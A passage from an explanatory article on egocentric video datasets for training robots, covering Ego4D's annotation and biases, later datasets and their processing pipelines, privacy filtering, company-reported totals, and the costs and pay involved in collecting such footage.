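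The last benchmark, forecasting, tests how well a model predicts where the wearer will walk, where their hands will be, what they will touch, and what their next 20 actions will be.

The first models the researchers tried were poor at most of this. In speech transcription, for example, the word error rate on Ego4D was above 60%. This rate, the usual score for transcription, is (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the model replaced, left out or added, and N is the number of words people said. The transcription model had learned from other recordings, and in Ego4D the volume rises and falls as the wearer turns their head.

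### Sixty-eight hours of annotation per hour of video

Grauman and colleagues report that annotation took more than 250,000 hours in total. Dividing this by the length of the footage gives:

250,000 ÷ 3,670 ≈ 68 hours of annotation per hour of video

Narration alone accounts for several of the 68 hours of annotation per hour of video. Two people each watched every clip twice, so at normal speed, just watching took four hours for each hour of video. The 250,000 hours also include labelling for the benchmarks, which covered only part of the footage. Annotators labelled between 48 and 865 hours of video, depending on the benchmark.

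So 68 is an average over very unequal amounts of work. An hour of video that annotators only narrated must have taken less, and an hour of conversation, with its face boxes and transcripts, probably took far more. Someone planning a similar collection without the benchmarks can expect a lower figure, but it's impossible to say how much lower because Grauman and colleagues don't say how the total divides between narration and the benchmarks.

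According to the journal version, the annotators worked full-time for nearly a year. But 250,000 hours split equally among 300 people is about 830 hours each, or five months of 40-hour weeks. So either many annotators joined late or left early, or the true total is well above 250,000 hours.

The figure doesn't include de-identification, which added 1.56 hours per hour of video in Pittsburgh. It also doesn't appear to include recruiting, mailing cameras, training wearers or the researchers' own time, for which the teams published no totals.

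### Known biases

Grauman and colleagues acknowledge that Ego4D does not fully represent daily life around the world. Most wearers lived in cities or university towns. The pandemic kept people at home, so the footage shows a lot of cooking, cleaning and crafts but few large public events. All the annotators worked in two African cities, and their word choices affect the narrations, so a model trained on them could pick up local names for tools or foods.

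They also say there is relatively little data from Rwanda. The team in Kigali filmed over 150 hours, but only part of that is in the first release, and it comes from 14 people.

Ego4D's footage may be less diverse than you would expect from recordings made in nine countries. All the recording in Saudi Arabia took place on one university's campus, and only three of the 66 camera wearers there were born in the country. The wearers came from 20 countries, so their footage is varied, but it shows little of how most Saudis live.

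Another limitation, which Grauman and colleagues don't list, is that each site chose its own activities and cameras, so differences between countries are mixed up with differences in what people were doing and how they filmed it. All the Japanese footage is of cooking or handicrafts, for instance, and much of the skilled manual work comes from Pittsburgh and Catania. If a model does worse on one country's video, the cause might be the place, the activity or the camera.

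Ego4D's wearers are still much more varied than those of earlier egocentric datasets. About 64% of them gave details about themselves. Of these, 45% were women and 96 people were over 50. They reported 79 occupations.

### After the release

Anyone who wants the videos has to sign a licence that lists the permitted uses, and approval takes about two days. The full dataset is too big for some research groups to store or process, so the consortium lets people download only the part they need for one benchmark.

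Meta AI and the universities launched a public competition with cash prizes in March 2022. By the time of the journal version, 178 teams had taken part over several rounds, and the best results on some tasks were up to 300% better than the first models' results. In one of the 2022 rounds, 80% of the teams were mostly academics, which Grauman and colleagues take as a sign that groups without a large company's computers can use the data.

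In early 2023, Grauman and colleagues released a second version of Ego4D with more video and more labels. In the later journal version of their paper, they highlighted that other researchers had used the footage to train robots, which was not among the original benchmarks.

The Ego4D team then began a follow-up called Ego-Exo, which adds one or more external cameras synchronized with the one on the wearer's head. When someone breaks an egg for an omelette, the head camera records a close view of the hands and bowl, while the external cameras record the whole body and the surrounding kitchen.

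## How did collection grow from thousands of hours to millions?

The first public collections of egocentric video after Ego4D were smaller, because the researchers behind them cared more about precise sensors than about length. Collections grew sharply in 2025, when a company called Build AI released 10,000 hours of video from factory workers and then 100,405 hours of manual labour. In 2026 several companies reported totals of more than a million hours, but most of that footage is private, so outsiders can't check it.

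Most of the growth came from two changes. Companies put cameras on people who were already at work, which produced hours of footage per person without staging scenes. They also used software for much of the sorting and labelling that human annotators had done for Ego4D.

The table lists the main public datasets in rough order of release. Most of the figures come from a comparison by Amirian and colleagues. Build AI publishes the average hours per worker but not the number of workers, so the two headcounts marked "about" are estimates from dividing total hours by that average.

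| Dataset | Hours | People | Device | Setting | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | Seven makes of camera | Daily life | Own agreement |
| Ego-Exo4D | 221 egocentric (1,286 over all views) | 740 | Aria glasses and fixed cameras | Sport, music, dance, cooking, bike repair, health care | Own agreement |
| EgoDex | 829 | Not reported | Apple Vision Pro headset | 194 tabletop tasks | CC BY-NC-ND |
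| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | About 2,100 | Head camera | Factories | Apache 2.0 |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | About 14,200 | Head camera with fisheye lens | Manual labour | Apache 2.0 |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 2,087 | Aria glasses, custom rigs, phones | Laboratories and everyday places | Not reported |
| EgoLive | 1,680 | Recruited operators | Headset with two cameras | Homes, shops, pharmacies | Described as open source |
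| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 | Contributors' phones | 83% workplaces, 17% households | CC BY 4.0 |
| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 | Employees in 11 countries | Hat with six cameras | Workplaces | CC BY 4.0 |

The newer and larger datasets are also easier for a robot company to use, because their CC BY and Apache 2.0 licences allow commercial use, which EgoDex's licence forbids.

### Better sensors, fewer hours

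Many of the researchers behind Ego4D went on to film skilled activities. *Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury et al., 2023) describes recordings of 740 people playing football, dancing, climbing, cooking and repairing bicycles. Each wore Aria glasses, a research device from Meta that also tracks the eyes, while four or five cameras on tripods filmed them. The 5,035 recordings average 2.6 minutes each and total about 220 hours. The better-known figure of 1,286 hours counts each camera's footage separately. Counted that way, RoboCap-10k would total 60,000 hours, because its hat has six cameras.

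Unlike the Ego4D sites, the 12 labs that made the recordings followed common guidelines and used the same equipment, which cost under $3,000, not counting the glasses, phone and laptop. To synchronise the videos, someone showed each camera in turn a phone displaying a changing QR code that contained the time. A person later checked that every tripod camera's video was within one frame of the glasses' video.

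This method gives several precise views of the same movement, but it needs a lot of work per hour of video. Annotation alone took more than 200,000 hours. That is over 900 hours for each hour of egocentric video, or about 156 if all the views are counted, compared with 68 for Ego4D. The team also recruited 52 coaches and teachers to comment on the performances. They saved labour on de-identification because most of the filming took place where no one would walk past.

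Apple's researchers avoided much of the labelling in *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) by recording people wearing the Vision Pro, a headset that already tracks its wearer's hands. It logged the position and angle of 25 joints in each hand 30 times a second, with a confidence value for every joint. Wearers paused the recording between demonstrations, which marked where each began and ended. Many tasks came in pairs that undo each other, such as plugging in a charger and removing it, so nobody had to reset the table off camera. The data collectors typed brief notes, which GPT-4 turned into descriptions.

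The collection produced 338,000 demonstrations, averaging about nine seconds each. Without modern video compression, they would have filled more than 500 terabytes, about 250 times the size of the released files.

The headset's hand positions are still estimates. In *EgoLive*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) show frames in which EgoDex's hand skeletons miss the real hands, although they chose the frames to promote their own dataset. Hughes and colleagues add that nobody can recalculate the positions with better software, because such releases lack the raw video from the headset's several cameras.

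The growth in egocentric video has so far come mainly from companies that recruit people to record it. Hoque and colleagues had expected it to accumulate as headsets and smart glasses became common, much as text and photographs have on the web.

### One camera and a working day

Build AI needed much less equipment. Each worker wore one head camera, and Egocentric-10K has no measured hand positions. The average worker recorded 4.68 hours for the first dataset and 7.06 hours, close to a full working day, for the second.

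Egocentric-100K has ten times as many hours of video as its predecessor, Egocentric-10K, but at a much lower resolution. Its frames are 456 by 256 pixels, down from 1,920 by 1,080, or about one-eighteenth as many pixels. That is probably enough to tell that someone is sewing, but a needle or a fingertip is hard to locate.

Even so, teleoperation has produced far less data. *HumanScale* (2026) estimates that all public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours, a fifth of this dataset.

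### Universities, employers and phone owners

A university consortium can get many labs to record in the same way, which helps with experiments but doesn't produce many hours. In *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer et al., 2026), for example, academic labs recorded the same six tasks, including folding a T-shirt and putting a cup on a saucer. Each lab used one to eight people and 8 to 12 places for each task, and recorded in units of about five minutes. Objects stayed within an area of roughly 40 by 60 centimetres. The labs recorded 75 hours in total.

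Two companies supplied the other 1,285 hours, or almost 95%. Levin, Doriwala and Matsuda write that their employer, the data company Scale AI, contributed recordings and engineering support. The companies covered far more tasks, but they also told people to keep their hands in view, be decisive and avoid hesitating.

The consortium also provides a shared system for adding data. Labs upload their files, and software converts the new ones into a common format every night, so a lab can add recordings without building its own processing system. By November 2026 the project's website listed 4,003 hours, about three times the figure in the paper.

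For RoboCap-10k, Hughes and colleagues recruited wearers through employers instead. Companies in 11 countries let their staff wear a 250-gram hat at work. In each country, a local lead finds the companies and coordinates the people who train wearers and rotate the hats. The six cameras produce a total of 24 megabits of video a second, or 10.8 gigabytes an hour, so the hat's 214.5 gigabytes of storage fill in about 20 hours. Every one to three days, someone copies the recordings to other storage and takes them to a regional data centre.

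One agreement with a company can bring in many workers, each with hours of practised work to record. But the footage depends on which companies agree. India and the Philippines supply about two-thirds of RoboCap-10k, and six of the 11 countries supply less than 1% each. Recording through an employer also makes it harder to know whether workers feel free to refuse.

Hub Labs, a company in San Francisco, asks individuals to record with their own phones. For its HubEgo-100K dataset, contributors strap the phone to their head and film a named task during their normal work, without a script. Amirian and colleagues call the collection crowd-sourced but don't explain how the company finds people. The median contributor recorded 21.3 minutes, and the average was 49.7 minutes because a few recorded much more. The half who recorded least supplied at most about a fifth of the hours.

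The advantage of this approach is variety. Amirian and colleagues count 15,548 environments, although a workshop shared by three contributors counts as three environments. The drawbacks are that the 56 phone models have different, uncalibrated lenses, and the company has to find a new person for every 50 minutes of footage. At that rate, a million hours would take about 1.2 million contributors, compared with about 142,000 at Egocentric-100K's average number of hours per worker.

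Small teams can also record with devices they already have. In *EgoKit*, Yu, Murat and colleagues (2026) wrote apps that record the same way on Android phones, iPhones, Aria glasses and three kinds of headset. About $151 of ordinary accessories adds a camera on each wrist. The devices still have limits; the Vision Pro, for instance, can record from only one of the two wrist cameras.

### What software does to HubEgo's recordings

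Amirian and colleagues process HubEgo's footage in nine stages:

1. An app records the video and the readings from the phone's motion sensors.
2. Software checks both for signs that the phone was not on someone's head, and removes that footage.
3. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, divides each recording into segments and keeps those in which the hands are doing the named task.
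4. Two such models look for hands in one frame per second, and a frame counts if either model finds one. The software drops recordings with too few hands and cuts long stretches without any.
5. Other models check a frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text, such as screens and number plates. The software cuts out what they find, with five seconds on either side. If a face or text appears in just one checked frame, it withholds the whole segment.
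6. Each remaining segment becomes an episode, and software divides any that last over 30 minutes.
7. Software measures gaps between frames and checks that the video and sensor readings share one timeline.
8. The team balances the hours across 56 types of task so that none dominates.
9. A model describes each episode in a few words, lists its steps, and labels the action, difficulty and kind of place.

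Stages two to seven run automatically on all the footage, but if a human reviewer has made a decision, it overrides the software's output. At Ego4D's Pittsburgh site, people spent 1.56 hours on privacy checks for every hour of video.

The quality of the results is hard to judge. Amirian and colleagues estimate that a hand is visible in 94.7% of the frames they sampled and that people are on task 96.9% of the time. Both estimates come from the models that selected the footage, so a mistake in the selection would also inflate them. No human has audited the annotations.

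Amirian and colleagues publish no error rate for the privacy filter either. If a passer-by is in view for one second, the software may never check a frame that shows them. Cutting out the faces it does find is safer than blurring them, but the company can do this only because it wants to see hands.

The annotation is also much coarser than Ego4D's. HubEgo has 72,754 descriptions averaging 7.4 words, which is about seven descriptions per hour of video, while Ego4D has more than 1,000 sentences per hour. HubEgo also has a longer list of steps for each episode, but without marking when each step happens. The software therefore saves so much labour partly because it produces less detailed annotation.

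Li and colleagues automate more detailed descriptions for EgoLive, which researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com recorded with a two-camera headset. Their software divides each video into actions of about 1 to 20 seconds, and a model describes the hands, the object and the movement. The model gets the action wrong in two of the four examples they show. In one of these, a person spreads out and unfolds a duvet, but the model writes that they fold a quilt. Four examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and Li and colleagues don't report one for the whole dataset.

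Li and colleagues measure how accurately the software estimates distance. The average error is 3 mm at 0.5 metres, 5 mm at 0.9 metres and 18 mm at 3.5 metres. However, these figures come from a patterned board in a test room, and a moving hand partly hidden by an object is harder to measure. For hands, they mostly check by eye that the estimated skeletons line up with the images.

### Calibrating RoboCap's hats

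Ego4D's teams didn't measure hand positions, so they didn't have to calibrate their cameras for that. Hughes and colleagues use a geometric rule to make their correction for every session.

Suppose two cameras on the hat both see the same screw. The direction of the screw from the first camera fixes a line in the second camera's image, and the screw has to appear somewhere on that line. If it appears to one side, the calibration is wrong. In symbols:

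x′ᵀ [t]ₓ R x = 0

Here x and x′ are the directions of the screw from the two cameras, R is the rotation between the cameras, t is the distance and direction from one to the other, and [t]ₓ means taking the cross product with t. The software adjusts the rotations until the left side is as close to zero as possible for all the matched details. It keeps t at the value measured in the factory, because the equation would still hold if t were doubled.

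An earlier version of the method corrected the cameras two at a time. The current version holds a front camera fixed and solves for the other five together. Each camera gets a single correction, so corrections from different pairs can't contradict each other.

Points then lie 0.62 pixels from where they should be in the typical hat and 0.99 in the worst. These errors are low partly because the software rejects a session if the front cameras remain off by more than one pixel or the side cameras by more than 1.5. They also don't convert directly into errors in depth, because they measure how far a point is from the line, while depth depends on where along the line the point appears.

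Hughes and colleagues compared their other estimates with motion capture, in which fixed cameras track markers on the body. The head position was typically off by 3 mm. On a company test that also included simulated movements, the hand joints were off by 9.2 mm on average. The error on another test was 4.5 mm, but this measures only the hand's shape, not its position, because the estimated hand was first shifted, turned and resized to fit the real one.

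### Faces that the detector misses

Ordinary face detectors learn from photographs taken at eye level. RoboCap's cameras point down from a hat and have fisheye lenses, so many faces are small, distorted or at the edge of the image. Hughes and colleagues therefore trained their own detector on about 1,000 hours of footage in which people had drawn boxes around the faces.

They tested the detector on 1,336 faces from sessions not used to train it. They counted a face as found if the overlap between its box and the detector's box was at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered. At the setting used for the release, the detector found 77.3% of the faces in individual frames, missing about 300. With a stricter threshold of 50%, it found 73.4%. RetinaFace, an existing detector, found about 25% at either threshold.

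At another setting, the detector found 87.7% of faces but drew four times as many boxes around things that weren't faces. Blurring those could hide the hands and tools the dataset was made to record, so Hughes and colleagues chose the setting with one false box in every 20 frames and accepted that it would miss more faces. It found only 51% of the smallest ones.

Some faces the detector misses are still blurred, because the software follows each detected face forwards and backwards through the video. If the detector misses someone in one frame but finds them in the next, the blur should cover both. The software also enlarges the box around each face by 15% before blurring. Someone in the distance whom the detector never finds stays unblurred. Hughes and colleagues don't report how many faces are visible in the finished videos, and in describing the blurring they don't mention a final human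 check like the one in Pittsburgh.

Human annotators still cut RoboCap's recordings into episodes, and a second person reviews every cut. A model writes the captions. Reviewers checked the captions for 1,000 hours of recordings against the video, but the team used their corrections to improve the captioning system rather than to fix the released captions.

### Company totals in 2026

The largest figures come from companies that sell recordings or use them to train their own robots. These figures are hard to compare because each company counts something different.

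Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up, pays people to record their work with a camera that weighs less than 45 grams. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports the company's claim that its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing, and its aim of reaching over 10 million by March 2027. Recording a million hours in 30 days would take about 4,200 people working eight hours a day, or 33,000 working one hour a day. A large network could do that, but the company's figure counts all hours recorded, whether or not they passed a check.

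JD.com announced a plan in March 2026 to collect 5 million hours of human video within a year and 10 million within two. According to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026), the company wants to involve more than 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people. Split among 600,000 people, 10 million hours is about 17 hours each, so recruiting them is probably the harder part. The dataset JD.com has released, EgoLive, contains 1,680 hours, about one six-thousandth of the planned total.

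Gasgoo also reports that the phone company China Mobile and Daimon Robotics plan to train members of the public as data collectors, starting with one site in Chenzhou and 1,000 sets of equipment. They expect to collect a million hours a year at full capacity. If they don't add more sets, each would have to record for almost three hours every day.

In August 2026 the American robot company Figure launched Index, an app that pays people to film chores. In October Figure's founder said that users had uploaded 37.5 million videos and that the app had over 1.26 million downloads in 112 countries. The total hours depend on the average length of a video, which those figures don't include. The videos would come to 625,000 hours if they averaged a minute, but only about 104,000 if they averaged ten seconds.

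Mifeng, a company that grew out of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, says it has made 20,000 recording devices and produced more than a million hours of data. Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* reports the same number of hours for Maniformer, an AgiBot subsidiary that is apparently the same company. This data was collected without a robot and may include more than head-camera video.

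Nvidia announced in November that it had used more than 400,000 hours of egocentric video to pretrain its robot model GR00T 2. This makes totals of that size credible, but it doesn't confirm any other company's figure.

### Recorded, usable and released hours

Not all recorded hours are usable. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, 易 (2026), a journalist at the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that the industry separately counts the hours people record, the hours a platform approves and the hours a client finally accepts. The reporter recorded about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores for Mifeng's platform, which approved a little over 20 minutes.

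JD.com claims that 95% of its data is valid, but Gasgoo doesn't report what counts as valid or who checked. Companies that instruct people to keep their hands in view should lose less footage than Ego4D would. Still, total recorded hours are a poor measure of usable data without the share that was usable.

Only about a quarter of the Ego4D footage in *Ego Guidance* (2026) was usable for training a robot policy. The paper started with 3,976 hours, more than the original release, probably because later versions added video. According to Amirian and colleagues, removing unsteady footage left 1,893 hours, and also requiring a visible hand left 975. The discarded footage may still suit other uses, such as memory assistants. *Ego Guidance* also discarded some teleoperation data, keeping 66% of DROID's robot recordings.

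Released hours are a third quantity, and a dataset's name can overstate them. HubEgo-100K is named for the 100,000 hours that Hub Labs plans to publish, but only about 10,000 are available so far. Only the first 10,000 hours of EgoSuite-Open100K were available by November. Totals can also change quickly. Li and colleagues counted 1,059 available hours of Xperience-10M, while Hughes and colleagues later listed 10,000.

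Robot makers complain more about the quality of data than about its quantity. Several told Yicai Global that the data they buy is inconsistent. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robot company Unbounded Dynamics, said that purpose-built collection sites lack the complexity of real factories and shops. Some robot companies have responded by collecting their own data, although this also gives them a reason to criticise their suppliers.

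Another problem is repetition. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Huxiu that repeating one video 100,000 times would add hours but hardly any useful information. Buyers seem to agree. The head of Memories.ai told Shao that customers increasingly want a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles, including wrist views that show exactly when a hand touches something.

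Labels also cause problems. Rick Zhuang of Nvidia, which works with Memories.ai, told Shao that human review is essential when a hand moves only slightly, an object is partly hidden or it is unclear where one action ends and the next begins. 易 reports that clients sometimes send back footage that has passed a first check because it lacks information about the movements or shows the wrong task. By then the data company has paid for labour, equipment and processing.

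## What does an hour of this data cost?

In China in 2026, an hour of head-camera video sold for about 100 to 300 yuan, or $14 to $43 at 7 yuan to the dollar. The person wearing the camera usually earned 10 to 45 yuan of that. The rest had to cover recruitment, cameras, storage, checking, labelling and rejected footage. Labelling an hour of video in detail by hand would cost far more than 300 yuan, even at Chinese wages, so these prices are possible only if software does most of the labelling.

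Ego4D is the best-documented collection, but the only public figures for its costs are hours of work. Grauman and colleagues thank several funders, including public bodies in Britain, Italy and the United States, but give no amounts, and there seems to be no public budget for the whole project. Berrill reports in *Facebook announces project to solve AI first-person views* that academic grants funded it. That is probably true only of the universities' share, because Facebook ran the annotation and paid people to record in its own laboratories.

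### What camera wearers earn

Pay depends partly on whether an employer is already paying for the wearer's time. 易 describes a seamstress who gets a supplement for every hour she does her normal job wearing a head camera handed out by her factory. Other people do tasks specifically to record them. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* repeats a report by the news site Rest of World about Gao Bo, who films herself doing housework for six hours a day. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* covers people who work with handheld grippers, which move like a robot's hand. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes jobs on Instawork, an American staffing app.

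| Who records | Pay per hour | Which hours count | Who provides the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment worker (易) | 10 yuan on top of wages | Every hour worn | The factory |
| Gao Bo, at home (EconoTimes) | 20 yuan | Not stated | Not stated |
| People using handheld grippers (The Standard) | About 20 yuan, or 200 yuan a day | Not stated | Not stated |
| Contributors to Mifeng's platform (易) | 20 to 45 yuan | Approved hours only | The contributor, who rents it for 19 to 39 yuan a day |
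| Instawork's workers in the US (Komando) | $13 to $25, sometimes up to $50 | Accepted footage only | Instawork |

The 45 yuan on Mifeng's platform is a maximum. A demonstrator quoted it at a company event in August, according to 张 (2026), in *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包*. When 易 tried the platform in October, it paid a base rate of 20 yuan per usable hour, plus a bonus of 0, 20, 23 or 25 yuan an hour depending on how many usable hours the person had recorded that day. Renting a camera cost 19 yuan a day during a promotion, with a one-week minimum, and about 39 yuan a day otherwise. Someone on the base rate who pays 39 yuan needs almost two usable hours a day to cover the rent.

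Instawork usually pays the equivalent of about 90 to 175 yuan an hour, several times the Chinese rates. Komando mentions one man who got $80 for two hours of footage. Some of the jobs require five cameras, on the head, chest and both wrists, which may explain part of the gap, but the difference between American and Chinese wages probably explains more. None of these articles gives a rate for India, one of RoboCap-10k's two main sources.

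Figure reported its payments by the video. 张 reports that people uploaded 16 million videos and received $15 million while Figure was testing its Index app, or about 94 cents per video. That would match Instawork's usual rates if the videos averaged between about 2 minutes 15 seconds and 4 minutes 20 seconds. If they averaged ten seconds, Figure would be paying almost $340 an hour. 张 doesn't give the average length or say whether Figure paid for every video, so outsiders can't work out an hourly rate.

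### Finding people and supplying cameras

Recruitment is harder to price. 易 reports that an order may pass through several subcontractors before it reaches the person with the camera. Small firms find the factories and warehouses, labour agencies supply the people, and each presumably takes a share. Some vendors deal with workplaces directly. Scroll.in reports that two in Guangdong province told Rest of World they worked with dozens of electronics and packaging factories. It also mentions recruitment at a care centre for the elderly and a kiwifruit farm.

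Other companies already have suitable staff. Yicai Global's *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots How to Do Work* describes Wang Yanan, a former delivery rider who used to collect self-driving car data for his current employer. He now films himself folding clothes and making sandwiches, and can record more than 200 clips a day in a home.

The cost of recruitment depends largely on how much each person records. 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* reports that Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley data company, has nearly 2 million hours of data and a network of 4,000 collectors. If those 4,000 people recorded all of it, they averaged about 500 hours each, far more than HubEgo's contributors or Egocentric-100K's workers.

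If recruiting and training each person takes two hours of staff time, finding enough people to record 1,000 hours of video would take 2,400 staff hours for HubEgo (about 1,200 contributors), 284 for Egocentric-100K (142 workers) and four for Maxinsights (two collectors). Maxinsights' approach would be by far the cheapest, but the footage would show only two people's ways of working.

Maxinsights says that fewer than ten full-time employees run its collection. Yuan Rizheng founded EgoScale, a Chinese data company that shares its name with an Nvidia research project. He says in 雷峰网's interview *对话 EgoScale 创始人* that fewer than 20 full-time staff manage about 1,500 collectors a month, most of them mothers. Both companies' counts may leave out local coordinators and outsourced staff, so the actual amount of supervision could be higher. Yuan also says he trains collectors by telling them how much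 money they will lose if they film from the wrong angle.

Extra cameras are expensive because each one also adds video to send, process and store. Maxinsights reduced its headset from six cameras to four partly to cut costs, and EgoScale uses a cap with two. Yuan argues that customers who want to see hands at work don't need to pay for a view behind the wearer. Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group proposed using an ordinary smartphone on a neck mount instead, 易 reports. Mifeng's chief executive, whose company makes the cameras, expects mass production to make real recordings cheaper than simulation.

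Storage costs little for a small collection. Even with RoboCap's six cameras, 1,000 hours would fit on one large hard disk, but a million hours would need about a thousand such disks, not counting backups. Transferring the video can take more labour. If it is recorded on memory cards, someone nearby has to collect and copy them, and Yuan says middlemen take a cut. EgoScale's caps upload their video wirelessly, so collectors get feedback the same day and new tasks the next.

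### Preparing and rejecting footage

After recording, a vendor has to clean, label and check the video. If the customer wants exact movements, the vendor also has to reconstruct the hands in 3D and trace their paths. EgoScale delivers synchronised video from both cameras, motion sensor readings, calibration data, descriptions of each task, the start and end of each action, hand positions and quality scores. About 800 people work on annotation at EgoScale, roughly one for every two collectors, even though software labels the video before people check it.

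Preparing the recordings for robot training may cost more than making them. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that recording an hour costs about 100 yuan and preparing it costs another 500 to 700, EconoTimes reports. Processing costs may be falling. JD.com claims to have cut its own by 60%, according to Gasgoo, which gives neither the starting cost nor the new one.

Companies report very different shares of usable footage. JD.com claims 95%. Yuan puts EgoScale at 80% and says that many competitors manage only 50%, or even 10%. In 易's half-hour trial of Mifeng's platform, the share was roughly 70%. The companies have data to sell, and they may not all be measuring the same thing.

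Rejections cost more the later they happen. Let r be the cost of recording an hour and p the cost of preparing it. If the vendor keeps a share a of what people record, and the customer accepts a share b of what the vendor prepares, the cost per accepted hour is:

C = (r/a + p)/b

At the expert's figure of 100 yuan for recording and a middle figure of 600 for preparation, an accepted hour costs 700 yuan if nothing is rejected. If the vendor rejects 10% of the footage before preparing it, the cost rises to 711 yuan. If the customer instead rejects 10% after preparation, the cost rises to 778 yuan, because the vendor has already paid to prepare the rejected footage.

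A company that pays by the hour worked also pays for unusable footage. Mifeng and Instawork don't pay for footage they reject, so the camera wearer isn't paid for the time spent recording it.

### Sale prices and vendor revenue

易 got the price of 100 to 300 yuan an hour by asking companies, and it covers data recorded without a robot. The expert's cost figures add up to 600 to 800 yuan an hour. If both described the same product, vendors would lose hundreds of yuan on every hour they sold.

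These prices are probably for different products. 易 says some customers buy plain video for pretraining, while others want exact movements in a form that suits a particular robot. The expert's figure is for footage prepared for robot training, so it may include much more labelling than the cheaper video gets. EconoTimes doesn't say what the preparation consists of.

Some of the figures may also be per recorded hour and others per usable hour. At a wage of 20 yuan per recorded hour, each usable hour costs 25 yuan in wages if 80% of the footage is usable, but 200 yuan if only 10% is. The expert's figure of 100 yuan for recording is far more than most Chinese wearers earn, so it presumably includes cameras, supervision and the subcontractors' share.

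Another possibility is that vendors sell the same footage several times. Suppose an hour of footage costs 700 yuan to produce. A single customer would have to pay the full 700 yuan to cover that, but three customers could each pay about 233 yuan an hour, which is within the range 易 reports.

The price per hour is also unclear from revenue figures. Maxinsights forecasts annual recurring revenue of about $250 million for 2026, compared with about $1 million in revenue the year before. If it earned that $250 million by selling each of its 2 million hours once, the average price would be $125 an hour, or 875 yuan. But the company says it can now record up to 450,000 hours a month. If it recorded that much all year and sold each hour once for the same total revenue, the average price would be about $46 an hour, or 320 yuan.

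High revenue doesn't guarantee a profit. Yuan says that at most five companies in China make money from egocentric data, including his own. One vendor 易 visited, which sells cameras, recordings and data-management software together, says it broke even in 2025.

Investors expect much more business. The Chinese broker Zheshang Securities forecasts that the market for collecting robot-training data will grow from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174.1 billion in 2030, including 102.8 billion for egocentric data. The 2026 figure is about $300 million, not much more than Maxinsights alone expects to earn, so the forecast may leave out American vendors. It also depends on demand growing enormously while prices fall. 易 notes that nobody has reliable figures for current sales.

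### Why one buyer's data is hard to sell to another

Buyers often have footage made to order. According to EconoTimes' account of the ChinaTalk article, a buyer may specify the lighting, background and movements. The contract may also bar the vendor from offering the same recordings to anyone else. The article says vendors have little bargaining power, which would make such terms hard to refuse.

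Even if the first customer didn't buy exclusive rights, a second customer may need the data in another form. Yuan says some of his customers want video cropped to 4:3, others want a particular resolution, and others want files packaged for robots. He could list about 30 such details. Converting the files introduces errors, and customers change their requirements after delivery as they learn what helps their models. The vendor can reuse the original video but has to pay for some of the preparation again.

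Exclusive rights don't always get the buyer unique footage. Yuan explains that labour agencies work for several vendors. When a crew finishes one vendor's order, the agency looks for work from another vendor and may send the same people to film the same places again. The second vendor's recordings are legally new, but a model can learn little more from them. One large customer told Yuan that it had seen samples from 40 or 50 vendors and that several looked the same.

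General-purpose footage is easier to resell because it doesn't depend on one customer's robot or filming instructions. EgoScale starts each new project by checking how much of its existing footage it can reuse. But footage of ordinary chores is also the easiest for competitors to record, and 易 expects its price to fall. Footage of complicated tasks or rare settings, and recordings with exact movement or touch data, may keep a higher price.

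### The cost of steering a robot

Teleoperation usually costs more because it requires a robot as well as a person. The resulting data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, according to 易. Chen reports in *Hype or real cash flow* that AgiBot, which runs a collection site in Shanghai, sells its data for up to several hundred yuan an hour.

Much of the operator's time produces nothing usable. He He, a vice-president of JD.com's technology division, said that a year earlier, eight hours of steering a robot had yielded only one hour of usable data, according to 张. The company also had to pay for the premises and electricity.

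DROID shows how hard it is to estimate labour from a project's length. Its 50 collectors recorded 350 hours in 12 months, an average of seven hours each. At He's ratio of eight hours of work per recorded hour, they would have worked 2,800 hours, or 56 each. If they had all worked full-time, at 2,000 hours a year, they would have worked 100,000 hours, or 286 per recorded hour. Most were presumably part-time, so the true figure should be well below that.

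*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, estimates the cost from AgiBot's own statements. AgiBot counts its output in clips, which average 10.7 seconds in its public dataset (1,001,552 clips, 2,976.4 hours). A reporter saw one station, set up as a drinks shop, record about 200 clips in a day, or about 36 minutes. But the whole site had recorded just over a million clips in about nine months. Divided among 100 robots, that is 6.6 minutes per robot per day.

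The newsletter's calculation uses an assumed operator wage of 21 to 26 yuan an hour. For the robot, it uses 308,100 yuan, the average price of a humanoid from Leju, another Chinese company. Spread over three years, that price comes to 281 yuan a day.

| Output per robot | Operator's pay per usable hour | Robot per usable hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes a day | 265 to 416 yuan | 473 yuan | About 740 to 890 yuan |
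| 6.6 minutes a day | 1,431 to 2,244 yuan | 2,555 yuan | About 3,990 to 4,800 yuan |

Neither estimate includes annotation, premises or quality checks. The lower estimate falls within the range of sale prices, but at the higher one the seller would lose heavily on every hour.

The higher estimate probably overstates the cost of labour because it assumes that every robot has an operator all day, when some may stand idle for lack of one. But an idle robot still loses value, so the calculation does show why output per robot matters so much. Idle time matters less for a head camera because the camera is cheap.

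### A budget for 1,000 usable hours

Suppose a company in China wants 1,000 usable hours of labelled head-camera video. Assume that 80% of the footage is usable, so people have to record 1,250 hours. Everyone earns 25 yuan an hour, and the company pays for every recorded hour. It rents cameras for 39 yuan a day each, Mifeng's normal rate, and each camera records for five hours a day.

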